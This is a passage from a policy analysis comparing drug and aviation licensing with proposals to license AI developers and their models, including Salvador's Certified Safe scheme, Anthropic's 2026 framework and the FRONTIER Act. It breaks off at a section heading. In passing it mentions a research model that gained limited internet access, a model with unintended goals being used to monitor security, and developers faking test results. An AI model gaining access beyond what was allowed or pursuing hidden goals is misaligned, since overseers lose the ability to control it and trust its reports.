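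In the US, the company's quality control unit releases each batch, and federal law does not require the person in charge to hold a particular degree. The European rule makes it clearer who within the company is responsible. But the qualified person is not independent, because the manufacturer usually pays their salary, and refusing to certify a valuable batch may bring much the same pressure as the head of an American quality unit would face.

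| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| **Permission to open a drug factory** | Annual registration, with no federal GMP license | Manufacturing authorization after an inspection |
| **Check on the factory for a new drug** | Part of the decision on the drug | Part of the decision on the drug, in addition to the factory's own authorization |
| **Release of each batch** | The company's quality control unit | A named qualified person |

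### The US once issued two licenses for biologics

American law once licensed makers of medicines directly. In 1901, the St. Louis health department was making its own diphtheria antitoxin, a treatment prepared from horse blood. One of its horses developed tetanus, and thirteen children died after being given serum from that horse. That autumn, nine children in Camden, New Jersey, died of tetanus after receiving contaminated smallpox vaccine.

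Congress responded with the Biologics Control Act of 1902. Anyone selling vaccines, serums or antitoxins across state lines had to make them in an establishment with a federal license, and government inspectors could enter at any reasonable hour. Labels had to show the maker's name, address and license number, as well as an expiry date. Focusing on the establishment made sense because scientists of the time had few ways to analyze a serum and could learn more by inspecting the stables and the laboratory than by testing the product.

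The Public Health Service Act of 1944 required a manufacturer to hold one license for its establishment and another for each product. Cutter had both when it shipped live polio virus in 1955. The arrangement lasted about half a century and is the closest American precedent for licensing an AI developer and its models separately.

By the 1990s, biotechnology companies and the government had come to see the second license as a burden. The two applications overlapped, and the establishment application called for details of floor plans, water systems and air systems that inspectors could check on site. Laboratories could also analyze a purified antibody or a genetically engineered protein far more precisely than anyone could analyze horse serum in 1902, so reviewers had less need to infer a product's quality from the place where a company made it.

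The old system also made it difficult to use contractors. A plant that did a significant part of the manufacturing generally needed its own license, so a small company with a promising drug might have to build a factory before it knew whether the drug would sell. In 1996 the FDA dropped the establishment license for antibodies and several other types of biotechnology products. It also allowed a company to apply without owning the plant if the company took responsibility for meeting the standards. Scholar Rock's arrangement with Bloomington depends on that change.

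Congress extended the reform to all biologics in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997, which replaced both licenses with one and required the FDA to reduce the differences between its reviews of biologics and of ordinary drugs. The FDA issued its rules for the single license in 1999.

The merger of the two licenses weakens the case for separate paperwork much more than the case for checking both the product and the facility. The law still requires one finding about the biologic and another about the facility, and the FDA can refuse the license if either is unfavorable. A government could likewise examine both an AI developer and its model in a single decision. But a separate establishment license had the advantage that the regulator could suspend or revoke it without acting on each of the producer's drugs individually.

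### From inspection findings to a consent decree

The FDA has no factory license to revoke, so it relies on a series of other measures. Inspectors list possible violations on Form 483 and give it to the plant's management on the last day of the inspection. FDA (2025) noted on the Bloomington form that these were observations and not a final agency decision. A company normally has to reply within 15 working days for the agency to consider its answer before taking further action. Bloomington replied on August 4, 15 working days after the inspection ended.

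The FDA then classifies the inspection in one of three ways. "No Action Indicated" means that inspectors found nothing serious, "Voluntary Action Indicated" means that the company can correct the problems without formal action, and "Official Action Indicated" means that the agency may take regulatory measures. A plant classified as "Official Action Indicated" can lose its customers before any court is involved, as the apitegromab case shows.

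A warning letter is the usual next step. Fierce Pharma's *Novo gets FDA warning letter at troubled Indiana site* reported that the FDA posted the Bloomington letter, dated November 20, on its website on December 11. The FDA addressed it to Novo Nordisk's chief executive and acknowledged that contamination had begun before the company bought the plant. The agency was concerned that potentially contaminated drugs had continued to ship well after the purchase, and it recommended that Novo Nordisk examine quality oversight at the other plants acquired in the same deal. It also asked for independent reviews of how the plant investigated failures and handled complaints. The company had 15 working days to respond.

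In the letter, the FDA warned that it might withhold approval of new drugs, seize products or ask a court for an injunction, but it imposed no fine and did not close the plant. The FDA generally cannot order a company to recall a drug, but few companies refuse a recall request, because the agency can warn the public and go to court. In the Bloomington case, Novo Nordisk agreed to contact its customers about recalls after a call with FDA officials on September 26, 2025, and several recalls followed.

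Federal drug law also lets the FDA withdraw a drug's approval if the manufacturing facilities are inadequate and the company does not correct them within a reasonable time after written notice (Social Security Administration, *P.L. 75–717*, 1938).

The FDA can put a foreign factory on an import alert for GMP failures. Officials at the border can then detain its drugs without testing them, and the factory has to show that it has corrected its problems to get off the list. The FDA sometimes exempts particular drugs to avoid shortages. US law lets the agency refuse a shipment that only "appears" to be adulterated, which is easier to establish than an actual violation. Since 2012 the law has also treated a drug as adulterated if its factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection, so a foreign plant gains little by keeping inspectors out.

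In the United States, the most serious cases often end in a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. The company typically agrees to stop making some or all of its drugs until an outside expert certifies the plant and the FDA accepts the result. It may also have to pay for later inspections, and it can be held in contempt of court if it breaches the decree. In 2002 the drug maker Schering-Plough agreed to pay $500 million under a decree covering plants in New Jersey and Puerto Rico. The government can also bring criminal charges. The FDA does not have to take these steps in order and can go directly to court when the danger is urgent.

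### Changing the process after approval

Approval covers how a company makes a drug as well as the drug itself, so the company must assess how a new process would affect the product before using it. The information it must then send the FDA depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's quality in a way that could affect safety or effectiveness.

| Risk of the change | What the company must do | Example |
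|---|---|---|
| **Substantial** | Get FDA approval before selling the changed product | A different method of sterilization |
| **Moderate** | Notify the FDA and wait 30 days, then sell unless the agency objects | A new container that does not affect the drug's quality |
| **Moderate, but safe to start at once** | Notify the FDA and start selling when the agency receives the notice | An additional test that gives more assurance of quality |
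| **Minimal** | Describe the change in the next annual report | Removing an ingredient that only colored the tablet |

A filtration change like the one behind the Cutter polio vaccine disaster would probably need advance approval today, because it could affect whether live virus survives. Moving a drug's sterile filling to a different plant also generally needs advance approval, which is one reason a company cannot quickly replace a contractor that fails an inspection.

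As in aviation, the company first decides which category applies, and it has a reason to choose a lower one. During the 30-day wait, the FDA can tell the company that the change needs full approval. If the FDA later rejects a change the company has already made, it can order the company to stop distributing drugs made with that change. The FDA has less opportunity to correct a mistake when the company reports a change only in an annual report, which the agency may read many months later.

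A company can also agree on a change with the FDA in advance by submitting a protocol that describes the change, the tests it will run and the results it would accept. If the FDA approves the protocol, the company can often make the change later with a shorter notice. The agency still reviews the method, but before the company has spent money on new equipment.

The guideline ICH Q12 takes this idea further. The International Council for Harmonisation, a body through which drug regulators and companies write common technical standards, adopted it in 2019. Under Q12, the company and the regulator agree on a drug's "established conditions", the parts of the manufacturing process and its controls that are necessary to assure quality. The company has to report changes to these conditions and get approval before making the riskier changes. It can handle other changes through its own quality system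 without reporting them.

A company that can demonstrate more about its manufacturing process has to submit fewer changes to the regulator. For example, if a machine blends a powder and the company knows little about that step, it may have to commit to a fixed speed and mixing time. If its experiments show that speed hardly matters within a wide range, the regulator might accept the range or leave speed out of the established conditions. A company that can measure the evenness of the blend as it forms might commit mainly to achieving an even blend, and adjust the machine as needed.

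Under Q12, this freedom depends on an effective quality system and compliance with GMP. The company must be able to recognize a change, judge its risk, involve the right experts and check the results, including when a supplier or contractor makes the change. Inspectors examine that system, and if they find serious failings, the regulator can restrict the company's freedom to change an approved product without asking first.

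Inspectors have to look at how the system works in practice, because the documents can be misleading. The Bloomington plant had a written procedure for spotting trends in its problems, but according to the FDA, it missed the trend in hair contamination partly because the procedure's search terms and time periods were too limited.

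## The case for licensing both the AI developer and the model

Since 1999, a company making a biologic in the United States has needed one license instead of two, but the FDA still examines both the medicine and the plant. Advocates of separate licenses for AI developers and their models therefore have to show that each check catches failures the other misses. They also have the harder task of showing that two licenses protect the public better than one license with more conditions.

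### What testing a model leaves out

Outside evaluators can learn a good deal about a newly trained model's abilities, and how well its safeguards hold up, by spending several weeks trying to make it design a pathogen or break into a computer network. But these tests can't show whether someone has stolen a copy of the model. *Certified Safe* (Salvador 2024) points out that a model's weights amount to a single computer file, so a thief who copies it avoids the cost of training. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, which would not have changed the results of any test of the model.

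The evaluators also cannot tell whether the company will report accidents. That depends on whether employees know whom to tell, whether managers punish them for reporting, and whether anyone keeps records.

A regulator that checks models only at release can miss risks from internal deployment, because the developer's staff may have been using the model for some time by then. Problems can arise even earlier, during training. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access.

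Changes made after approval create another gap. If the developer fine-tunes an approved model, the evaluators can retest it only if someone at the company tells them about the change. As in aviation and drug regulation, the company is the first to judge whether a change matters.

Inspecting the company does not ensure that its models are safe. A developer can guard its weights, report every incident and supervise its staff, and still train a model that helps a novice make a weapon. Developers can predict a model's overall performance fairly well from the amount of computing used to train it, but particular abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. A conscientious company is more likely to look for a dangerous ability, but may still miss it.

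### Licensing proposals from 2023 and 2024

Researchers from AI companies, universities and policy institutes made an early version of this argument in 2023. They suggested that a license to release a model might not be enough for the most dangerous systems, because thieves could steal a model before its release and some developers might never release theirs. A second license, for development, could require protection against theft, a register of risks and incidents, and a risk assessment before each training run. They cited as precedents the special certificates that experimental aircraft need and the US program that registers and inspects laboratories holding dangerous pathogens. They left open whether to license the activity or the company, and thought that licensing the AI systems of the time might be too burdensome.

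In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing system run by an independent oversight body. Under the text from Blumenthal's office, companies developing advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register. To get a license, they would have to supply information about their models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants.

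The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, a supportive commentary, described the framework as issuing licenses for models like GPT-4. But the conditions apply to the developer, which must have a testing program, and the senators did not specify any result that a model must achieve. Under the text as written, a company could test its model properly, find a serious danger and still meet the conditions for a license.

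In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) reported that the two senators were pressing in September 2026 for a vote on a later, different bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. They had told congressional leaders that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

### How "Certified Safe" would work

Salvador's proposal is much more detailed. It adapts the FAA's type certificate to AI, with a hypothetical Federal AI Administration as the regulator. A developer first reports how much computing it plans to use to train a model. If the plan exceeds 10²⁶ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), the developer needs permission to start training. No model had exceeded that threshold when Salvador wrote.

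The developer then applies for a **training authorization**. In the application, the developer describes the model's design and training data, gives a timetable, and predicts how well the model will perform at various points during training. The developer must also show that its safety measures and data centers are adequate for a model of the predicted ability. A board of officials and independent experts checks these claims, paying particular attention to the predictions.

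During training, the developer tests saved versions of the model and compares the results with its forecasts. If the results fall outside the agreed range, the developer must revise its forecasts and may need stronger security. The board could halt training if, for example, the model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and was likely to improve much further.

Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer draw up the **certification basis**, the list of requirements the finished model must meet, and plan experiments to test each one. As in aviation, the regulator can add special conditions for unusual features; the Airbus A380 had 32. If early tests suggested that a model could browse the internet by itself, the regulator might require it to follow the files that list which parts of a website automated visitors should avoid.

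After training, the developer runs the experiments and argues that the results satisfy each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer in advance which ones. If the model passes, the regulator issues a **deployment card** stating how the developer may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal. The card can also require outside monitoring, emergency shutdown procedures and security at the sites that run the model.

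The regulator also issues instructions for continued safety, modeled on aircraft maintenance instructions. The developer must keep testing the model as new techniques make it more capable, report incidents, and notify the regulator before fine-tuning the model to fix a safety problem. Inspectors visit the company, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the certificate.

The main idea Salvador borrowed from the production certificate was approving the place where the work happens. The regulator could approve a data center for one model, or in advance for all models up to a given security level, based on how well-equipped an attacker the data center could keep out. Salvador's scheme has no counterpart to an aircraft factory's approved quality system or accountable manager. Salvador described the focus of regulation as "precisely the model itself". The board would consider the developer's maturity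 and experience when deciding how closely to supervise a project, but would not pass or fail the company itself.

This is therefore a license for the model with some checks on the company. Salvador recognized that a developer might fake its results, secretly use a model internally, or deploy a different model from the one the regulator had approved. These risks all come from the developer, so a supporter of two licenses would want the regulator to assess the developer's honesty and controls before the developer applied to train a model.

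The computing threshold is another weakness. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argued in 2025 that recent events had undermined the assumption that new abilities come mainly from larger initial training runs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that such thresholds would have missed some "reasoning" models that were plainly at the frontier. Salvador counted the computing used for fine-tuning as well as for initial training, and would have let the regulator include some smaller models with unusual features. But if a dangerous model still falls below the threshold, the regulator also never checks its developer's security, because that check begins when the developer applies to train the model.

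### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models and would be subject to the rules, proposed obligations for frontier developers in its Advanced AI Framework. They would apply only to companies that develop models using more than 10²⁵ operations in training, a tenth of Salvador's figure. A company would also have to either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

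*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguished thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities and the model's impact. Anthropic combined the first two. This exempts small companies, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's income. A start-up that spent $300 million a year and earned little would have none of these duties, even if it published the weights of a dangerous model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Anthropic acknowledged that a threshold based on abilities might make sense as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

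The framework mixes duties on the company with duties on particular models:

| Duty | Attaches to | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework**, with a named officer responsible for it | Developer | All the time, with a yearly certification of compliance |
| **Security program**, including attempts to break into its own systems | Developer | All the time |
| **Incident reports** to the government | Developer | Within 15 days of discovering a critical incident |
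| **Public risk report** | Developer, covering its public models and any substantially riskier internal ones | At least every six months |
| **System card** | Model | On general release, if the model is materially more capable than earlier ones or has materially weaker safeguards |
| **Independent evaluation** | Both, because the evaluator examines models and reviews the company's risk report | Regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment |

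None of these duties is a license, since a developer would not need a certificate before starting work or an agency's approval before releasing each model. Anthropic said there should ultimately be a way to block or deter dangerous releases, but it offered a range of options instead of recommending one.

In the main option, an agency could act if it found any of four violations: the developer failed to complete and publish the required documents; it used an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest; it gave the evaluator too little time or access; or its own assessment, or the evaluator's, found that its models posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then fine the developer or prohibit it from deploying any more covered models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict models already in use.

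Suppose a developer with a new model ready has failed to publish a risk report. The agency could hold back the new model until the developer published the report, even if the model itself was safe, while customers kept using the old ones. The FDA put similar pressure on the Bloomington plant when it refused to approve apitegromab. A regulator can therefore press a company to correct a fault by withholding approval of its next product, even without a company license to suspend.

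But the four violations do not include poor security or failure to report an incident, which are two of the main reasons for regulating the company. The agency could not use this remedy, its most powerful sanction, against a developer that left its weights exposed unless an evaluator concluded that the weak security made the company's models a catastrophic risk. Anthropic did propose civil penalties for unreported incidents.

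To guard against overreach, Anthropic also suggested that the agency should not be able to act on its own assessment of the risk. If the developer and a qualified evaluator both wrongly judged a model safe, the agency would have little ground to intervene. The FAA, in contrast, must itself find that an aircraft has no unsafe feature.

In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed modeling AI regulation on agencies like the FAA. His comparison is mainly with the approval of aircraft designs. He wrote that frontier models, like airplanes, should undergo technical testing and auditing, and that the government should be able to block or reverse their release if they fall short. He also called for strong company security and prompt incident reports, but did not compare these with the certification of factories or airlines.

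Anthropic suggested licensing only the organizations that evaluate the developer. This would make their findings more trustworthy, but it would not license the developer itself, which trains the model and guards its weights. The comparison with the FAA therefore does not mean that Anthropic wants a full set of aviation-style licenses.

### The EU's combined assessment

European law already has a procedure for assessing an AI company and its product together. Under *Annex VII* of the EU AI Act, a company applies to a "notified body", an organization designated to check whether products meet EU rules. The notified body decides whether the company's quality system for designing, developing and testing AI is adequate. It then examines the technical documentation for each AI system and issues a certificate if the system meets the requirements.

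The notified body can ask for evidence beyond the company's paperwork, and must run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the company's. It can get access to the training data and, if everything else has proved insufficient, to the trained model. If the training data does not meet the requirements, the company has to retrain the system before applying again.

Both parts of the assessment continue after approval. The company must allow the notified body onto its premises and undergo periodic audits, which can include new tests of systems that already have certificates. It must report planned changes to its quality system and any planned product change that could affect compliance. The notified body decides whether a product change needs a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

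Annex VII covers few products, however. According to VDE, a German engineering association, its procedure is mandatory for biometric systems, the first category in the Act's Annex III, when the relevant technical standards or official specifications are not available. Biometric systems include those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions. The procedure does not cover frontier models themselves, for which the Act has separate rules.

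It is also too early to tell how well the procedure works. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The amendments took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). So Annex VII is evidence that lawmakers can write such a scheme for AI, but not yet evidence that the scheme makes AI safer.

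### Whether a second license would add protection

A regulator can make almost any duty on a developer a condition of approving its model. It could refuse approval until the developer had shown who can copy the weights, how employees report incidents, and who decides whether a change needs new tests. The regulator therefore doesn't need to license the developer separately just to examine how the company operates.

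A model license that the regulator grants only at release would come too late to protect the weights during training or to control internal deployment. The regulator could fix this by requiring approval earlier, as Salvador's scheme does with its training authorization. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point to nuclear power, where a company needs a permit to construct a reactor and then a separate license to operate the same reactor.

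In December 2026, Congress was considering other ways to oversee AI companies' internal work. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported that a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. The draft would also let the government require a company to keep a specified level of human oversight over its work. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, a long delay given how quickly AI changes.

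A developer license has a clearer advantage when a company has no approved model. If the company withdraws a model from sale and gives up its approval, the weights may still be on its servers and worth stealing. Its research methods are also valuable to a thief, and they are not tied to any single model. Conditions attached to a model's approval address these risks poorly. A developer license would cover them for as long as the company stayed in the business, though a law could impose the same duties on every developer without issuing a license.

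A developer license could also give the regulator a better choice of penalties. Suppose an inspector finds that hundreds of employees can copy the weights of an approved model. Suspending the model's approval would cut off its users without making the weights any more secure. With a developer license, the regulator could forbid new training until the company fixed its security, and leave the existing service running. Again, a law could provide this power without a developer license. Anthropic's option of blocking further releases would come close if it covered security failures.

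Only a license requires a developer to prove its competence before it starts work. Under a general legal duty, a new developer can start right away, and the regulator has to discover whether it is working badly. US makers of some nonprescription drugs can ship their products before any inspector has visited, and an AI developer could likewise train its first dangerous model before the regulator had looked at its security. Few companies can afford frontier training, so a regulator might get to know them all without licensing, but this may change as training becomes cheaper.

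Licensing both might also reduce repeated work. Under Annex VII, one approved quality system can cover several products, and a licensed frontier developer would likewise not have to prove its security again for every model. But the regulator might then test the models less thoroughly, as the FAA can when a factory has a production certificate. That would be unwise for AI, because a careful developer can still be unaware of what its model can do.

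Two licenses would also give developers a second set of decisions to challenge in court. Mark and Scher think that approval rules for models can survive constitutional challenges in the United States, and regard slow agency procedures as the bigger obstacle. They advise lawmakers to define exactly what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Lawmakers would have to do this for each license.

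The case for a separate developer license is strongest where the government approves models only at release, as it would under the proposed MONITOR Act described by Hashim and colleagues. It is much weaker where the regulator must also approve each training run and inspect the developer's security first. A developer license would then mostly add oversight of the company's work outside approved projects, including research, small training runs and models it has stopped selling.

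## The case for regulating the developer instead of each model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather have governments oversee the largest AI developers, of which they counted five to ten in the United States, than oversee individual models. They accept that some rules should still concern particular models or uses. But they think a law on frontier AI should apply to companies based on their size or spending, and should cover all of their risky activities.

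### Why the company may be the better target

One reason to regulate the developer is that thresholds based on training computation can miss capable reasoning models. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In the month of the veto, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold. Reasoning models also do better when they use more computation when answering, which a training threshold does not count.

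Even counting the operations is hard. A developer might use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved version, and lawmakers would have to decide whether that computing counts. A law could instead cover any model with a dangerous ability, but a developer could then avoid the law by not looking for such abilities. This is a serious drawback while governments depend on developers for much of what they know about them.

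Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. Officials can track spending more easily than technical changes, and start-ups would be exempt. A developer might split itself into several companies to stay below the limit, but the law already has ways to treat related companies as one. Cheap models from small companies may become dangerous too, which is harder to solve, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to it.

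The argument about thresholds concerns which companies the law should cover and leaves open what the regulator should check. A government could select companies by their spending and still require approval for each of their models.

Their point about changing models is a stronger objection to model approval. Developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to new software, so it is often unclear when an old model has become a new one. A narrow definition of "new model" would miss important changes, while a broad one would include trivial ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company might report at regular intervals on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add substantial ability or risk, whether or not it called the result a new model. The company would still judge which decisions were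 big enough to disclose, so it would have the same incentive as an aircraft manufacturer to play down changes.

Some risks also come from the company as a whole. Suppose a developer has a powerful model that can work by itself but has no secret information about pathogens, and a much weaker model that does. Testing each model separately might reveal little to worry about, although the two together could be dangerous. Similarly, if a model has goals that its developer did not intend, and the developer uses it to train later models and watch for security breaches, that fault could spread through the company.

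### A factory certificate without an approved design

Ball and Ramakrishnan leave the content of the rules open, partly because they may disagree about it themselves. They do not propose a developer license, but they list some possible rules without endorsing them. The lightest is a duty to disclose the company's riskiest activities. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with an operating license for each site, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff.

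Licensing developers without approving their models would be like issuing a production certificate without a type certificate. The FAA does not do this, because a factory's quality system exists to make each aircraft match an approved design. Without an approved design, inspectors could confirm only that the factory was following its own engineers' plans. An air operator certificate is perhaps a closer comparison, since a developer that hosts its own models runs a daily service, as an airline does. But airlines also need aircraft that the regulator has found safe.

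If regulators licensed only the developer, the public would lose an outside finding, made before release, that a particular model is safe enough. The regulator would also have no approved version to compare later changes against. Product approval misses some unsafe designs, as the RotaShield vaccine showed, but a producer license is not meant to catch any. Regulators have still found the idea of regulating the producer attractive, and the FDA tested certifying software firms so that it could review their products less.

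### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed legislative version of this approach is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write most of the rules, and a developer's duties would grow with its size:

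| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier** | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | A public report on each new or substantially modified model, and reports of serious incidents |
| **Large frontier** | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
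| **Very large frontier** | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

The bill only partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan, because every tier depends on the computing threshold. A company that spent $20 billion on models below the threshold would have no duties under the bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested that a law with a model threshold and duties on the whole company could be a sensible intermediate step. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, not lower them, so if smaller models became dangerous, Congress would have to change the law.

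A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current registration. This differs from a license because the company would only have to file its name, addresses, owners and contacts, and pay a fee. The text gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse to register a company for weak security or bad management. As with the FDA's register of drug factories, being listed would not mean that anyone had inspected the company.

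A company's safety framework must explain how the company sets its risk limits, tests models against them, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It must also cover how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents. Each year, an outside auditor checks whether the company has followed its own framework. The company may not make the auditor's pay depend on the result. A company with a weak framework could pass this audit, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements.

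**Licensed verifiers.** A private "independent verification organization" would also judge whether the largest developers' frameworks and safeguards were good enough, and would report at least every six months. The standard, whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is far vaguer than the rules for an airliner's design. The verifier would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hide unfavorable findings from the government. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that response is adequate. But the bill does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections, and an unfavorable opinion does not by itself block a release.

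Under the bill, only the verifiers need a license. To get one, they must show that they are independent of the AI industry and that their methods are adequate. A verifier can lose its license if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it found the problem and the developer ignored its advice. This gives it a reason to be strict. But developers choose which verifier to hire, which rewards leniency, and the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

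When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, the bill requires it to publish the model's intended uses, its restrictions and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. No official has to approve the report first. Someone must still decide which changes count as a "substantial modification", and the bill would give the Under Secretary 180 days to define the term. Developers must also report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that it happened.

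### State laws and the revised bill

The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July text had no time limit.

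The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives three examples of the laws this clause targeted. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework. It also requires frontier developers to publish a report with each new model and to report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act likewise requires large developers to publish a framework, and it requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 places closely related safety duties on developers. Neither California nor New York requires government approval before a company trains or releases a model.

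By early December 2026, Trahan had a revised version of the bill. Hashim and colleagues reported that it would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte was not a formal sponsor, though he and Trahan were still talking. The revised bill kept private verifiers and a federal power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues considered it the least prescriptive of the three main frontier AI bills then before Congress, because it contained no binding federal safety standards.

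### The White House deadline for outside auditors

Some of the largest developers are due to have outside auditors before Congress requires them. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

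On December 3, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed that the companies would hire external safety auditors by December 31. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that they also set January dates for control standards and reviews by company boards. The deadline is official, but the agreement is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has not passed, so its rules on verifiers' independence and access will not apply to these auditors.

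### Whether emergency powers can replace model approval

The main objection to regulating only the developer is that a sound process can still produce an unsafe model. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that its emergency powers cover that case.

Under the July text, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days. The Secretary would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too close to allow it. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and a person who willfully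 broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

This power is broader than approval at release in that it also covers training and internal use. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. But only very large developers need verifiers, so the Secretary might not learn of a smaller company's dangerous model in time.

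The power is also narrower than product approval. A catastrophic risk means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by the model. A fault that harmed people one at a time, as RotaShield did, would not qualify however many it harmed. The government would also have to show that the model is dangerous, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe. An order would not bind people who had already downloaded published weights and were acting independently.

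The July bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is still stronger than what some in the industry have offered. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

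Emergency orders therefore work well when someone already knows that a model is dangerous, but if the developer and its verifier have both missed the danger, the Secretary may learn of it only after the model has done harm.

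## The case for approving each model before release

Supporters of model approval want each frontier model to stay off the market until a regulator accepts the developer's evidence that it is safe enough. They expect this to stop some dangerous models and to make developers run tests they would otherwise skip.

### Why a veto produces evidence

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, such as selling it, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. A testing requirement is weaker if the regulator cannot block that step. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, required developers to report certain test results but did not make release depend on them.

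Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its new model has a dangerous flaw. A thorough test would cost $20 million and would find the flaw in time to fix it. Releasing a flawed model would cost the developer $200 million in lawsuits and lost customers, so the test would save it only $10 million on average, which is less than the test costs. But a flawed release would also cost other people $2 billion, so the test would save them $100 million on average. If a regulator requires the test before release, the developer will pay for it as long as it expects to earn more than $20 million from the model.

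Making the developer pay for all the harm would have a similar effect, but Shavell's analysis of liability implies that this works only if the developer has the money and the victims sue. The argument for a veto depends on the test working, because a developer will also pay for a useless test if the regulator insists on it.

The veto also affects how a company behaves between applications. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug companies earn more from their newest products than from older ones, so even a profitable company has reason to stay on good terms with the FDA. This incentive may be stronger in AI, where a leading model can fall behind within months.

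A regulator has less leverage once a product is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 follow-up studies. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of those promises. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, concluded in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* in 2024 that the FDA's power comes largely from its control over market entry. *Safe before sale*, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2023, proposed approval gates for general-purpose models. Developers would have to prove that their models were safe, and checks would continue after release.

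### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft

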